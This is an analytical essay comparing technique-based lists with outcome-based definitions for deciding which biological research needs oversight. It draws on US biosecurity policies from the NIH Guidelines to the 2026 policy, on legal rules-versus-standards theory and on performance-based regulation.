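# Defining dangerous research by technique or by outcome

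## What a definition of dangerous research has to do

Some research is risky enough that governments, funders and universities want someone to review it before it starts. They cannot look closely at everything, so they need a rule that describes in advance the few projects to review. The rule can list methods or materials, such as certain laboratory techniques, organisms or chemicals. Or it can list results, such as a germ that spreads more easily than it used to, and cover any work that might produce them, whatever the method. Much of the argument over which approach is better concerns biology, and most of the vocabulary comes from there, but lawmakers face the same choice with drugs, chemical weapons, crops and computing.

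### Dual-use and gain-of-function research

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or products someone could also use to cause serious harm. Taken literally, this includes work on growing baker's yeast more cheaply, since somebody could grow something more harmful with the same equipment, but nobody worries about that work. A study showing how a pathogen might get past an existing vaccine is more worrying, even if the scientists did it to build a better vaccine. A working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, acknowledged in *Proposed Strategies for Minimizing the Potential Misuse of Life Sciences Research* (2007) that arguably "virtually all life sciences research has dual use potential". Such a broad category doesn't help anyone decide what to review, so the group defined a narrower one, "dual use research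 of concern", for the work most open to misuse.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is harmless, although the phrase sounds sinister. Organisms gain functions in nature all the time, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, and scientists also cause such changes on purpose. The term applies equally to two examples in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* (Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale, 2023): bacteria and yeasts altered to make insulin for people with diabetes, and the work that made the phrase notorious around 2012, when two laboratories reported changing an avian influenza virus so that it could pass between mammals.

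The phrase "gain of function" is therefore a poor filter for dangerous research. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) searched the biomedical literature and found about 20,100 papers with the phrase in the title or abstract. After sorting them by machine and by hand, they judged that 145 concerned dangerous work, and 59 of those were reviews or commentary without experiments. The phrase also misses relevant papers. The same team had collected 62 papers in which researchers gave one microbe a disease-related ability taken from another, and only a dozen used the phrase in the title or abstract.

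### From trigger to decision

Oversight of research has three steps. First, some feature of a project, called the trigger, brings it under a rule. Then someone reviews the project, usually a university committee, the agency that would fund it, or a national panel. Finally, the people in charge allow the project, ask for changes or refuse it.

The US health department reviewed four projects in this way under its 2017 framework for work expected to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, according to *Research Reviews*, a page kept by ASPR, the department's preparedness office. For two projects, the reviewers recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and the funder wrote those changes into the terms of the grants. For the other two, the reviewers rejected the part that would have enhanced a pathogen. One of these went ahead without that part, and the other received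 no funding. A review can also lead to milder measures. Under an earlier US policy, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), researchers and their funder could agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which might limit where and how the researchers communicated their results.

Four projects is a small number for a framework that stood for years. It could mean that hardly anyone proposed such work, or that the trigger missed most of it. The record of reviews can't settle which, because a project that the trigger misses never reaches review. The trigger therefore matters more than it seems to, because although a careful committee can approve a harmless project after some delay, it can do nothing about a project that nobody sent it.

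The scientist who wants to do the work is usually the first to judge whether it meets the definition. The WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential. A definition has to work for somebody who is busy, knows the science better than any reviewer, and would rather avoid the paperwork.

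### What a rule can name

Rule-writers can define dangerous research by the technique it uses. For example, the safety guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research, cover experiments that use recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (roughly, DNA or RNA that someone has spliced or built).

A definition of dangerous research can name an agent or a substance. The US select agent list names organisms and toxins, and institutions that want to hold any of them must register with the government and submit their staff to background checks.

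A definition can instead name an outcome. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) covers work with any biological agent that might, for instance, make the agent spread more easily, if serious consequences for society could follow. Under this kind of definition, research is covered because of the capability it produces or could produce, whatever methods the researchers use.

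Rules can also combine triggers. The US policy of 2012 covered seven kinds of worrying result, but only in work with 15 listed agents and toxins, so an experiment with any other agent fell outside it, however alarming the result might be. Drawing on their experience of federal review boards, Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, propose a different combination for outcome-based rules, first selecting projects by their anticipated result and then assessing what would happen to society if containment failed.

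Critics of "list-based" rules in biosecurity often mean lists of organisms, and their complaints may not apply to rules about techniques. Here, "list-based" covers any closed list, whether of techniques, agents, substances or sequences, and "agent list" means a list of organisms or toxins. Rules about techniques and rules about organisms do share a weakness, which is that both rely on a proxy, meaning an easily checked feature that stands in for the risk. What people fear is an epidemic, and the rules use a technique or an organism's name to stand in for it.

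Techniques and organism names are proxies for danger, and they do not track it reliably. Before anyone knew what a virus was, let alone how to splice DNA, Louis Pasteur and Émile Roux produced a form of rabies that took hold faster in dogs. A rule about recombinant DNA would not have covered their work. Casadevall and Relman (2010), in an article on lists of microbial threats, observe that the smallpox virus was a much weaker threat when nearly everyone had been vaccinated against it. The threat depends on people's immunity, which no list of microbes records. Researchers now also combine parts of several organisms. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* gives the example of a virus assembled from several related strains, which has no obvious place on a list of names. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists*,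 conclude that for such work the species a part came from can be a "poor (or even misleading) proxy".

They still want to keep the lists, which work very well for controlling who may hold a dangerous organism or for making it a crime to hold one without permission. A police officer or a customs clerk can check a list of names. Casadevall and Relman add that prosecutors don't have to prove what the owner meant to do, because possession without registration is the offence. Problems arise when officials use a list written to control possession to decide which experiments need closer review.

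### Misses and false alarms

A definition of dangerous research can go wrong by leaving out a risky project (a miss) or by including a harmless one (a false alarm).

Agent lists can cover too little or too much, sometimes within the same family of viruses. Millett and colleagues point out that the US select agent list had only two entries for influenza A, so making another strain more dangerous would not have required enhanced federal oversight, even though that strain had already caused a pandemic. Export controls on "SARS-related coronaviruses" in several countries could have kept researchers from getting the COVID-19 virus when it was already infecting people around the world.

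Because dangerous projects are rare, even a good trigger catches mostly harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funders receive 10,000 proposals, of which 20 are dangerous, and that the trigger catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the rest. It then sends 18 dangerous and 499 harmless projects to review and misses 2 dangerous ones, so more than 96 per cent of the projects reviewed are harmless. If a stricter trigger catches only 1 per cent of the harmless projects but also only 60 per cent of the dangerous ones, the number sent to review falls from 517 to about 112, and the number of dangerous projects missed rises from 2 to 8. Whether the stricter trigger is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a few hundred delayed experiments, and much of the disagreement about definitions is about that comparison.

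False alarms can prevent useful research, though people who worry about pandemics tend to treat them as mere paperwork. Scientists who have a choice may leave a field with burdensome rules, and the field then never produces the vaccines it otherwise would have. Casadevall and Relman say there are "no good metrics" for research that nobody did, but they offer a clue. Scientists could study the toxins of the anthrax bacterium in a strain exempt from the US list, while every strain with the bacterium's outer capsule was on it. A search turned up 1,049 papers on the toxin and 171 on the capsule, although both matter to the disease. Casadevall and Relman blame the rules and may well be right, but they also mention that anthrax toxins have medical uses, which could account for some of the extra interest.

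A definition can also fail if researchers interpret it in a way that lets their work continue outside the policy, as the Congressional Research Service warns they could with a definition of gain-of-function research. Any wording allows some of this. Researchers can get around a closed list by using something that is not on it, and an outcome-based definition by saying they do not expect the outcome.

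### Outcomes intended, expected and observed

"Outcome" can mean what the researchers intend to produce, what informed people think the work may well produce whether or not anyone wants it, or what the work did produce. The US policy of July 2026 covers all three by including research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed result. A reviewer deciding whether an experiment should begin can use only the intended and expected outcomes, because there is no observed outcome yet. An observed outcome can still be a reason to halt a project halfway or to think hard before publishing, but by then the organism already exists.

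Research can have dangerous results that nobody intended. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered a mouse virus, hoping to improve the immune response to it, and found they had made it more lethal. A rule based only on intentions would have allowed that project, and one based on expected results would have caught it only if someone had predicted the outcome.

Researchers disagree about how often anyone can predict that an experiment will make a pathogen more dangerous. Casadevall and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the overall effect of a change beforehand, because virulence depends on the host as well as the microbe, and a change that strengthens one ability may weaken another. They therefore object to a proposed ban on any work that "could" make a pathogen more dangerous, since in their view nobody could say what it covers. Godbold and colleagues accept that the genome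 of a newly found virus does not reveal whether it could cause a pandemic. But they also hold that researchers can mostly tie the outcomes named in US rules to particular genetic changes, which would give reviewers some basis for judging proposed work.

These positions are closer than they look. Certainty about virulence requires the experiment, but triggering a review requires only a judgement that a bad result is likely enough to justify one, and people often make rough judgements like that. The objection still has force, because an outcome-based definition applied before the work also relies on a stand-in for the risk, somebody's forecast, which is much harder to check than a name on a list.

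### Why the evidence is indirect

No study has settled whether it is better to define dangerous research by technique or by outcome, and it is hard to see how one could. Catastrophic misuse of research is too rare for anyone to compare its frequency under the two kinds of definition. And when a country changes its rules, nobody can observe what would have happened under the old ones.

Data on smaller mishaps might help, but they are scattered. According to the Congressional Research Service, reporting requirements in the United States vary with the organism and the funder, some incidents are never reported outside the institution where they happened, and no single repository collects the rest. Some researchers conclude that weighing risks against benefits cannot reliably settle whether the riskiest gain-of-function work is worth doing. Others answer that people in other fields routinely make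 such assessments with incomplete data. The NSABB working group could not quantify either the amount of worrying research or the chance of misuse, but it recommended oversight anyway because the consequences could be severe.

The remaining evidence is indirect. The wording of a rule is the firmest kind. A closed list does not cover an organism it omits, so reading the list is enough to prove the gap, though not to establish whether anyone does dangerous work inside it. Case histories can show that someone did, but not how often, since people remember the striking cases and forget the thousands of dull ones. Legal theory gives reasons to expect that lists will miss some dangerous research and that broad standards will cause disputes, but it doesn't provide estimates of how large either effect is in a laboratory.

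Counts and surveys come closer to giving a rate, but their value depends on what they count. Millett and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of life scientists in which more than two-thirds of those who said their work had dual-use potential would have fallen outside the scope of US policy. That figure may overstate how much the policy misses, because "dual-use potential" covers nearly everything, and many of those projects were probably ones that no sensible rule would want to catch. Tests in which several reviewers judge the same proposal can show how much an outcome-based definition depends on who reads it, though the stakes are lower than in a real review.

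Other fields offer something closer to an experiment, because lawmakers have changed how they define banned drugs or regulated crops, and one can compare what people did before and after. Applying the results to virology needs care, because a drug seller who looks for a gap in the law is trying to get round it, whereas a virologist whose project falls outside a list may never have thought about the list.

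## The general argument against naming methods, and its limits

The case against naming methods has four premises, none of them peculiar to biology:

1. People can usually reach a dangerous result by more than one method.
2. A list contains only the methods, organisms or substances that its writers knew about and thought worth naming.
3. New methods appear faster than officials revise lists.
4. People who have to follow a list can often switch to something that isn't on it.

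If all four are true, a list of methods misses some dangerous work on the day it takes effect and misses more as the years pass. An outcome-based definition would not necessarily do better, because it also misses some dangerous work and takes more effort to apply.

### Gaps, delays and avoidance

Sometimes a scientist uses a method that is missing from the list simply because it suits the question. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, give an example from the two bird flu projects that caused the alarm of 2012. If "gain of function" meant only deliberate, directed genetic engineering, one of the projects would not have counted, because it relied on random changes, even though its result was much the same as the other's. Widening the definition to any manipulation of a pathogen would include that project, but they point out that it would also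 include the ordinary work of diagnostic laboratories, since growing a microbe gives it a chance to change.

Other gaps persist after they are known because officials are slow to update the lists, even when nobody is trying to evade the rules. In 2010 scientists identified a bacterium that belonged to a mostly harmless species but caused a disease much like anthrax. According to Millett and colleagues, the US select agent list did not include it until 2016, and many other control lists still lacked it in 2023.

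Then there is deliberate avoidance, where someone reads the list and arranges the work to fall outside it.

These failures need different remedies. Updating the list of methods faster fixes delays, but it doesn't close a gap that nobody has noticed, and someone determined to avoid the rules can read the new version and work around it. An outcome-based definition helps most with innocent gaps, because an honest scientist who expects a dangerous result will report it whatever the method. It does less to stop a dishonest scientist from evading the rules.

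### Creative compliance

Avoidance is best documented in tax and accounting. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, the legal scholar Doreen McBarnet (2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, some conducted with Christopher Whelan. She calls obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose "creative compliance". For instance, British employers had to pay national insurance (a payroll charge) on salaries but not on shares, so financial firms began paying large bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine, which employees could sell at once but which wasn't traded on any such exchange.

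Her other main example is closer to the problem of defining research. A British parent company had to include the debts and losses of its subsidiaries in its accounts. Under the 1985 law, a firm was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity or controlled who sat on its board. A company could therefore own exactly half of another firm, appoint half its directors, and give those directors two votes each, which gave it complete control while keeping the firm's debts off its books. In 1989 Parliament replaced the tests with a broader definition based on whether the parent actually exercised control, and deliberately declined to define control further. Companies responded by forming 50-50 joint ventures in which they said neither partner exercised control, and the debts stayed out of both partners' accounts.

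The 1989 definition is about as close as company law gets to an outcome-based definition, but people still found a way around it. It may have prevented a good deal of avoidance, but McBarnet describes individual cases, which can't show how common avoidance was.

She also found that broad principles tend to turn back into rules. One accounting standard required companies to report the substance of a transaction, whatever its legal form. It took nine years and four drafts because critics thought it too vague. Their demands for guidance produced detailed examples, which some people read as new rules. Enforcers were also timid. By 2001 the panel that policed British company accounts had never used its power to override technical compliance when accounts were misleading, and it had invoked the substance standard only once, against a small company. Its members had reason to worry about losing in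 court, and their chairman thought the powers "draconian". Anyone who writes an outcome-based definition for research should expect similar trouble. Scientists will reasonably ask whether their projects count, and after some years the officials' answers will amount to a list.

It is less clear how much avoidance to expect from scientists. McBarnet argues that creative compliance takes motive, resources and a habit of treating the law as "a material to be worked on", as well as loopholes. A company may save millions by restructuring, whereas a virologist who switches organisms avoids some paperwork and perhaps a year's wait, but may end up with a worse experiment. Switching also does harm only when the substitute is about as dangerous as the original. If the listed strain is dangerous and the unlisted one isn't, a scientist who changes strains to escape the forms has made the work safer. The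 exemption that let people study anthrax toxins in an unlisted strain presumably had some of this effect.

### Rules and standards

The choice between a list and an outcome test is a version of an older choice in law, between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules fit their purposes imperfectly. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer illustrated this with a restaurant that bans dogs so that diners can eat in peace. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out dogs that bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it allows every other kind of nuisance. In research oversight, over-inclusion produces false alarms and under-inclusion produces misses.

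Economists turned the choice into a comparison of costs. Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) was an early example, and Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) set out what has become the usual framework. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a judge decides the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write, and standards tend to cost more to apply, both for the person deciding what to do and for the official who later judges it.

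A rule is worth the effort of drafting when the same question comes up often, while a standard suits questions that are rare and different each time. Dangerous research fits neither description well. The dangerous projects are few and unlike one another, which favours a standard. But someone has to check every project, dangerous or not, against the definition, and a rule is better suited to a check made thousands of times a year.

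Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can easily find out what that is. This favours lists, but less than it seems to, because the standards he considers get their content only after people have acted, whereas a research committee gives its answer before the work starts. A scientist who asks the committee will therefore know what is required, but the difficulty is knowing whether to ask.

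Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as a separate question. A rule can have as many thresholds and exceptions as its drafters like, and these can follow the danger quite closely, so some complaints about lists apply only to short ones. In a later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), he adds that people devise schemes to get round simple commands, so some complexity may be unavoidable.

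### A worked example

Suppose that 100 projects would reach some dangerous outcome, and that a list of methods covers 80 of them and misses 20. If a quarter of the 80 then switch to unlisted methods that are just as dangerous, the list misses 40, twice as many, even though its writers made no new mistake.

To compare the list with an outcome test, suppose the 100 dangerous projects are among 10,000 proposals. The figures that follow are invented. Checking a proposal against the list takes six minutes, and a full review takes 20 hours. The list also catches 200 harmless projects. For the outcome test, someone spends two hours considering what each proposal might produce. This test catches 90 of the dangerous projects and 500 harmless ones.

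| Approach | Staff hours | Harmless projects reviewed | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, nobody switches | 6,600 | 200 | 20 |
| List, a quarter switch | 6,200 | 200 | 40 |
| Outcome test on every proposal | 31,800 | 500 | 10 |
| Outcome test on pathogen work only | 8,400 | 180 | 10 |

A list of named methods takes less work to administer when people evade it, because fewer projects come to review. If an agency reports a falling caseload, the list may be working or people may be evading it.

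The outcome test takes about 25,000 hours more than the list and holds up 300 more harmless projects. If each of those delays wastes 40 hours of a laboratory's time, the total difference is about 37,000 hours. For that extra time, the outcome test avoids 10 more misses than the list if nobody switches, at 3,720 hours each, and 30 more if a quarter switch, at about 1,250 hours each. The outcome test is therefore the better choice in both cases if avoiding a miss is worth more than 3,720 hours (roughly two years of one person's work), and the list is better in both if it is worth less than 1,250. Between those figures, the answer depends on how many people switch.

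Preventing an epidemic is easily worth two years of somebody's time, but most projects that wrongly go unreviewed would have ended without harm. The two years should therefore be weighed against the damage an epidemic would do, multiplied by a small and unknown probability.

The most important assumption is that people can forecast 90 of the 100 dangerous outcomes. If they can forecast only 60, the outcome test misses as many projects as the evaded list and costs about five times as much.

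The last row of the table is a compromise in which a quick check first picks out 1,000 proposals that involve pathogens, and only those get the two-hour forecast. Even if reviewers wrongly flag a fifth of the harmless ones, the total stays near the total for the list. This works only if the 1,000 include all the dangerous projects, so the first check has to be broad. It is still a proxy, and could miss dangerous work.

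### Rules about results in other industries

Safety regulators have long used rules that specify a result and leave the method open, usually called performance-based regulation. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (National Academies, 2018) compares such rules with the alternatives in the pipeline and offshore oil industries. It sorts regulations by whether they prescribe means or ends, and by whether they address one contributor to a risk or the whole problem.

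The pipeline rules show why regulators want more than one kind of rule. Corrosion is well understood and has a reliable remedy, so US and Canadian regulators require it. For pressure, US regulators supply a formula for the safe maximum and let the designer choose the steel and wall thickness. The risk of damage from digging varies by neighbourhood, so each operator has to write its own prevention programme, as well as joining a system that people call before they dig. The broadest rules are general duties, such as "keep workplace free from recognized hazards", an example from a presentation by Coglianese, a legal scholar who served on the committee.

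In this scheme, a definition of dangerous research based on greater transmissibility resembles the pressure limit more than the general duty, because greater transmissibility is a step on the way to an epidemic. This makes the definition more usable than a rule against research that might cause an epidemic, but it means that an outcome-based definition can also be over- and under-inclusive. For example, it could cover work on a virus that spreads more easily but is still harmless.

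The committee's findings support the premise that lists go out of date. The National Academies warn that where technology varies or changes quickly, prescriptive rules may cease to apply or may obstruct something better. A 2016 rule on offshore wells therefore required a properly centred well casing but not the usual device for centring it. But when US regulators told gas distributors to build their own risk-management systems, many small utilities with tiny engineering departments complained that they would rather have plain instructions. A small college with one part-time safety officer might well prefer plain instructions to having to forecast the results of virology research.

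The comparison fails because an inspector can read a pressure gauge but has no similar way to measure the danger of a research proposal. Counting disasters doesn't help much either, as the committee acknowledges, because catastrophes are as rare in these industries as in research. Performance rules are therefore weakest when failure is rare and nobody can measure the danger in advance, as with dangerous research.

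Even in industries where outcomes are easier to measure, there is little evidence for performance-based rules. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, calls the reasons for using them "largely theoretical and conjectural". He would keep them as an option, but wants regulators to compare them with the alternatives and look closely at how each would be enforced. *Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, likewise treats performance standards as one tool among several, effective under some conditions. People can also cheat on a measured result. Coglianese (2015) wrote *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* in response to the diesel scandal, in which software in the cars recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted.

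A further difficulty in research is that a dangerous result can go unnoticed even after the experiment. Warmbrod and colleagues explain that scientists who accidentally make a strain more virulent won't know unless they measure virulence, and that repeating the experiment may give a different result.

### How definite a list is

Lists suit criminal law because they give people fair warning, as the rules on possession show. It would be much harsher to prosecute a scientist for failing to guess how an experiment would turn out.

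Still, lists can be less certain than they seem. Millett and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had to clarify whether export controls on "SARS-related coronaviruses" covered the virus behind COVID-19. The common lists of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls, had no such clarification. The weakened strains used in vaccines share a name with their dangerous ancestors, so US officials consider requests to exempt them case by case. US guidance is to give "careful review" to viruses that combine genes from listed and unlisted relatives. Millett and colleagues suggest citing entries in a standard taxonomic database, which would settle some arguments about names but not whether a hybrid is dangerous. A list is easy to apply to typical cases but requires expert judgement for borderline ones, and new kinds of work tend to be borderline.

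### Designs between a closed list and an open standard

Rule-writers don't have to choose between a bare list and a bare principle.

Drafters can make the list illustrative, so that its entries are examples of a stated principle and an organism isn't exempt merely because it is unlisted. Millett and colleagues ask that every list make plain whether it is illustrative or exhaustive. Readers who disagree about that will disagree about whether the rule covers anything unlisted. An illustrative list gives a scientist concrete examples to compare a project with, but it is much less useful to a prosecutor. The British accounting examples also suggest that readers may come to treat the examples as the whole rule.

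A catch-all clause extends the closed list to unlisted items with the same effect or purpose, as some drug laws do for chemical relatives of banned drugs. Listed items are still easy to identify, but the list saves little work. In the worked example, it would send 280 projects straight to review, and someone would still have to decide whether the clause covers any of the other 9,720.

Functional equivalence, which Millett and colleagues recommend, is narrower. The list's maintainers commit to adding any organism that does the same harm as a listed one, and they record why each entry is there so that others can recognise new candidates. The anthrax-like bacterium would have qualified as soon as scientists described it. Millett and colleagues would apply this only to whole organisms, because it can be difficult or impossible to show that a single piece of DNA accounts for the harm. They also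 want someone to check the published reasons, which might otherwise suggest new ways to misuse an organism.

They also suggest automatic updates, in which a pathogen would join a list of potential pandemic pathogens once tests showed that it attached to human cells above a set level and that people had no existing immunity. This would avoid waiting for a committee, but someone would still have to run the tests, and both measurements are proxies for pandemic potential. They also want pathogens to be removed from the list when appropriate, for example when a vaccine arrives or when a pathogen has already caused a pandemic and spread everywhere.

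Millett and colleagues argue that regulators should settle what a regime is for, then which biological functions it should control, and only then whether a list is the right tool. They would keep lists for whole organisms, but for parts of organisms they favour databases of worrying sequences and, increasingly, software that predicts what a sequence does. In 2010 the US National Academy of Sciences judged that nobody could predict risk from genetic data or would be able to in the "usefully near future". Millett and colleagues believe this has changed, and they point to tools that DNA suppliers have begun using to screen orders. Better prediction strengthens the case for outcome-based definitions more than any legal argument could, because forecasting is the weakest part of such definitions. But Millett and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to replace lists with broad principles have run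 into trouble, including disputes over what "endow or enhance pathogenicity" means in export law.

### Proposals to define concern by function

Virologists had proposed definitions by result well before this. At a 2014 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two bird flu teams, divided gain-of-function research into three categories by outcome. He used the phrase "of concern" only for the first, work that produces viruses with properties not found in nature, such as bird flu that spreads through the air between mammals. The second category was work that produces viruses more dangerous than the starting strain but no worse than others already in circulation. The third was work that makes viruses more dangerous to laboratory animals without appearing to threaten public health.

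Kawaoka's scheme is useful because it considers what the work adds to existing dangers, but someone has to know what those dangers are. Warmbrod and colleagues note that all the changes in the 2012 viruses were already circulating in nature, though no single strain had them all. Whether the result was "not found in nature" depends on whether one looks at the individual changes or their combination. A project's category also depends on its results, which a reviewer has to guess.

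The workshop took place during a US funding pause defined partly by outcome. The pause applied to work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. One speaker's list of dangerous work included adapting the MERS virus to laboratory animals, although scientists had no small animal in which to study the disease. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist, wanted the MERS restrictions lifted immediately for that reason. Others preferred to drop general labels. Michael Imperiale suggested that people "take each individual case and call it what it is", which is sensible advice for a committee but doesn't establish which cases the committee should review.

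Warmbrod and colleagues name four functions that deserve the most concern when a pathogen gains them: a wider range of hosts, easier transmission, greater ability to cause disease, and escape from vaccines or treatments. They would also keep the select agent list because they think organisms that pose exceptional risks should get automatic oversight, even though this covers some low-risk work. They note that scientists can sometimes study escape from a treatment using a virus fragment that cannot infect anyone. A definition based on function would send that work to review too, unless it also required that the material be able to spread.

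## What US rules for biological research cover and leave out

Over fifty years, US officials have tried most of these designs. Some of their rules name a technique, some name organisms, some name results, and some cover certain results only in certain organisms. Officials have often left an old rule in force when they added a new one, so a laboratory in 2026 may have to check one experiment against several definitions.

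### The NIH Guidelines and the Fink report

The oldest of these rules covers research by technique. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some were worried enough about the results to call for a pause. NIH issued guidelines for the work in 1976 and has amended them many times. In 2013 it added synthetic nucleic acids, since laboratories could by then buy genes made from scratch. A university that takes NIH money for this kind of research must follow the Guidelines in all such research, whoever pays for it.

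The NIH Guidelines cover a student who puts a jellyfish gene into a harmless bacterium, although they exempt much routine work from committee review. They don't cover a scientist who makes a natural pathogen more dangerous by growing it repeatedly and keeping the variants that do best. This distinction made more sense in 1976, when gene splicing was new, few laboratories did it, and nobody knew what would come of it. Using the technique was then a fair sign that an experiment's risks were unknown. Now most biology laboratories use it, so a reviewer can tell very little about an experiment's danger from whether it involves gene splicing.

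The Guidelines take results into account, but only for projects they already cover because of the technique used. For example, NIH's director must approve any deliberate transfer of drug resistance to a microbe that isn't known to acquire it naturally, if the transfer could make the disease harder to control. The select agent regulations have a similar rule that also covers selecting for resistance.

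The first influential American list of results appeared in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), by a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Fink report, as it is usually known, describes seven kinds of experiment that scientists should discuss before doing them. Six are mostly outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or making it resistant to useful drugs. The seventh, making it possible to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon, is closer to a purpose. The report ties none of the seven to a list of organisms or to a laboratory method.

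The committee offered the seven as illustrations and proposed that the biosafety committees already working under the NIH Guidelines do the reviewing. This was only advice, and the government did not put a similar list into policy until eight years later.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The 2012 US policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) covered a project only if it met three conditions. The project had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax. It had to be reasonably expected to produce one of seven listed effects. And its results had to be open to direct misuse that would threaten public health, agriculture or national security on a large scale. The policy made the agencies that fund research responsible for identifying such projects. A companion policy, issued in 2014 and effective the following year, gave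 universities some of that responsibility.

The agent list narrowed the Fink committee's categories. The committee had been concerned about making a harmless microbe virulent, but a list of dangerous agents does not include harmless microbes, so that category was left out. The 2014 policy also excluded computer modelling, because it covered only work that directly involved a listed agent.

The list of 15 names is defensible. The seven effects alone describe a good deal of ordinary microbiology, and a university office could rule out nearly all its projects by checking the list.

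### Pandemic potential without a list

The 2017 P3CO framework covered research reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. It had no list of agents. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if someone's work had made it more transmissible or virulent, by any method.

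This definition was based on outcomes, but it was narrow. A pathogen had to be likely both to spread easily and to cause serious illness in people, so one that spread very easily but made few people seriously ill could fall outside it. So could a pathogen that threatened only animals or crops. Natural pathogens did not count as "enhanced", however dangerous they were. The framework also exempted two activities, disease surveillance and vaccine development, and applied only to research that the health department was considering for funding.

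In May 2024 the government published a policy that would have merged the two systems. The first category combined nine outcomes with a longer agent list, which included every select agent and other organisms that laboratories handle under high containment. The second category covered any pathogen, listed or not, that researchers could reasonably expect to turn into one with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy would have used an agent list to identify the broader set of worrying projects and an outcome test to identify the few that might start a pandemic.

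Nobody found out how well this policy would work, because President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace it the day before it was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The instruction was part of Executive Order 14292.

The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. It defined this as research that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes. Read literally, this definition leaves out an experiment when the researchers aren't seeking the dangerous result and haven't yet produced it, even if every specialist expects it. In response, EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, urged officials to write a transparent policy that people could implement.

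### The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy

The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. The US government describes it as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) similarly describes the earlier frameworks as built around a limited list of regulated pathogens. That description is accurate for the 2012 and 2014 policies but not for P3CO, which had no list of pathogens.

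Most of the outcomes date back to the Fink report, and their wording is close to that used in 2012.

| Concern | Fink report (2004) | DURC policy (2012) | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More virulent pathogen, or a harmless microbe made virulent | More harmful listed agent | More harmful biological agent of any kind |
| Immunity | Shows how to defeat a vaccine | Disrupts immunity or vaccination without clinical or agricultural justification | Disrupts a beneficial immune response or vaccination |
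| Treatment | Resistance to useful drugs | Resistance to useful prevention or treatment | Same as 2012 |
| Detection | Evades detection | Evades detection | Same as 2012 |
| Spread | More transmissible | More stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate | Same as 2012 |
| Hosts | Changed host range | Changed host range or tropism | Same as 2012 |
| Susceptibility | Not included | More susceptible host population | More susceptible human, animal or plant population |
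| Extinct agents | Not included | Recreates a listed extinct agent | Recreates any eradicated or extinct agent |
| Weapons | Makes weaponisation possible | Not included | Not included |

(Tropism is the range of cells or tissues that an organism infects. The policies of 2012 and 2026 each count treatment and detection as a single outcome, which is how eight concerns make seven.)

Now that the agent list is gone, what the rules cover depends heavily on the definition of "biological agent". The term includes any microorganism or infectious material, or a component of one, that can harm a living thing. It also includes those that can spoil food, water or equipment, such as a mould that rots strawberries.

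The outcomes are broad as well. Most specify a direction, such as "increasing" transmissibility, but the one on hosts requires only "altering" the host range or tropism, which includes making a virus worse at infecting people. The outcome on immunity no longer has an exception for a clinical or agricultural justification. Without further conditions, the definition would cover much of microbiologists' everyday work.

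### Significant negative societal consequences

The work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", which the drafters define as substantial damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Their examples include a surge of patients that stops hospitals from working properly and the loss of trade in an important farm product. Smaller effects in several areas, including tourism and fishing, can add up to a significant consequence. An information hazard, meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread, can also count as one.

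This clause has to limit which projects the rules cover, as the agent list used to, and it's much harder to apply. The strawberry mould presumably doesn't meet it, unless somebody makes a mould that could ruin the whole crop. But the definition doesn't specify whether a reviewer should assume the organism escapes. A reviewer who assumes the laboratory will contain it could conclude that almost no project threatens society, while one who assumes a release, as Delarosa and colleagues propose, will find many more that do. Two committees could therefore agree about all the biology and still reach opposite conclusions about the same project.

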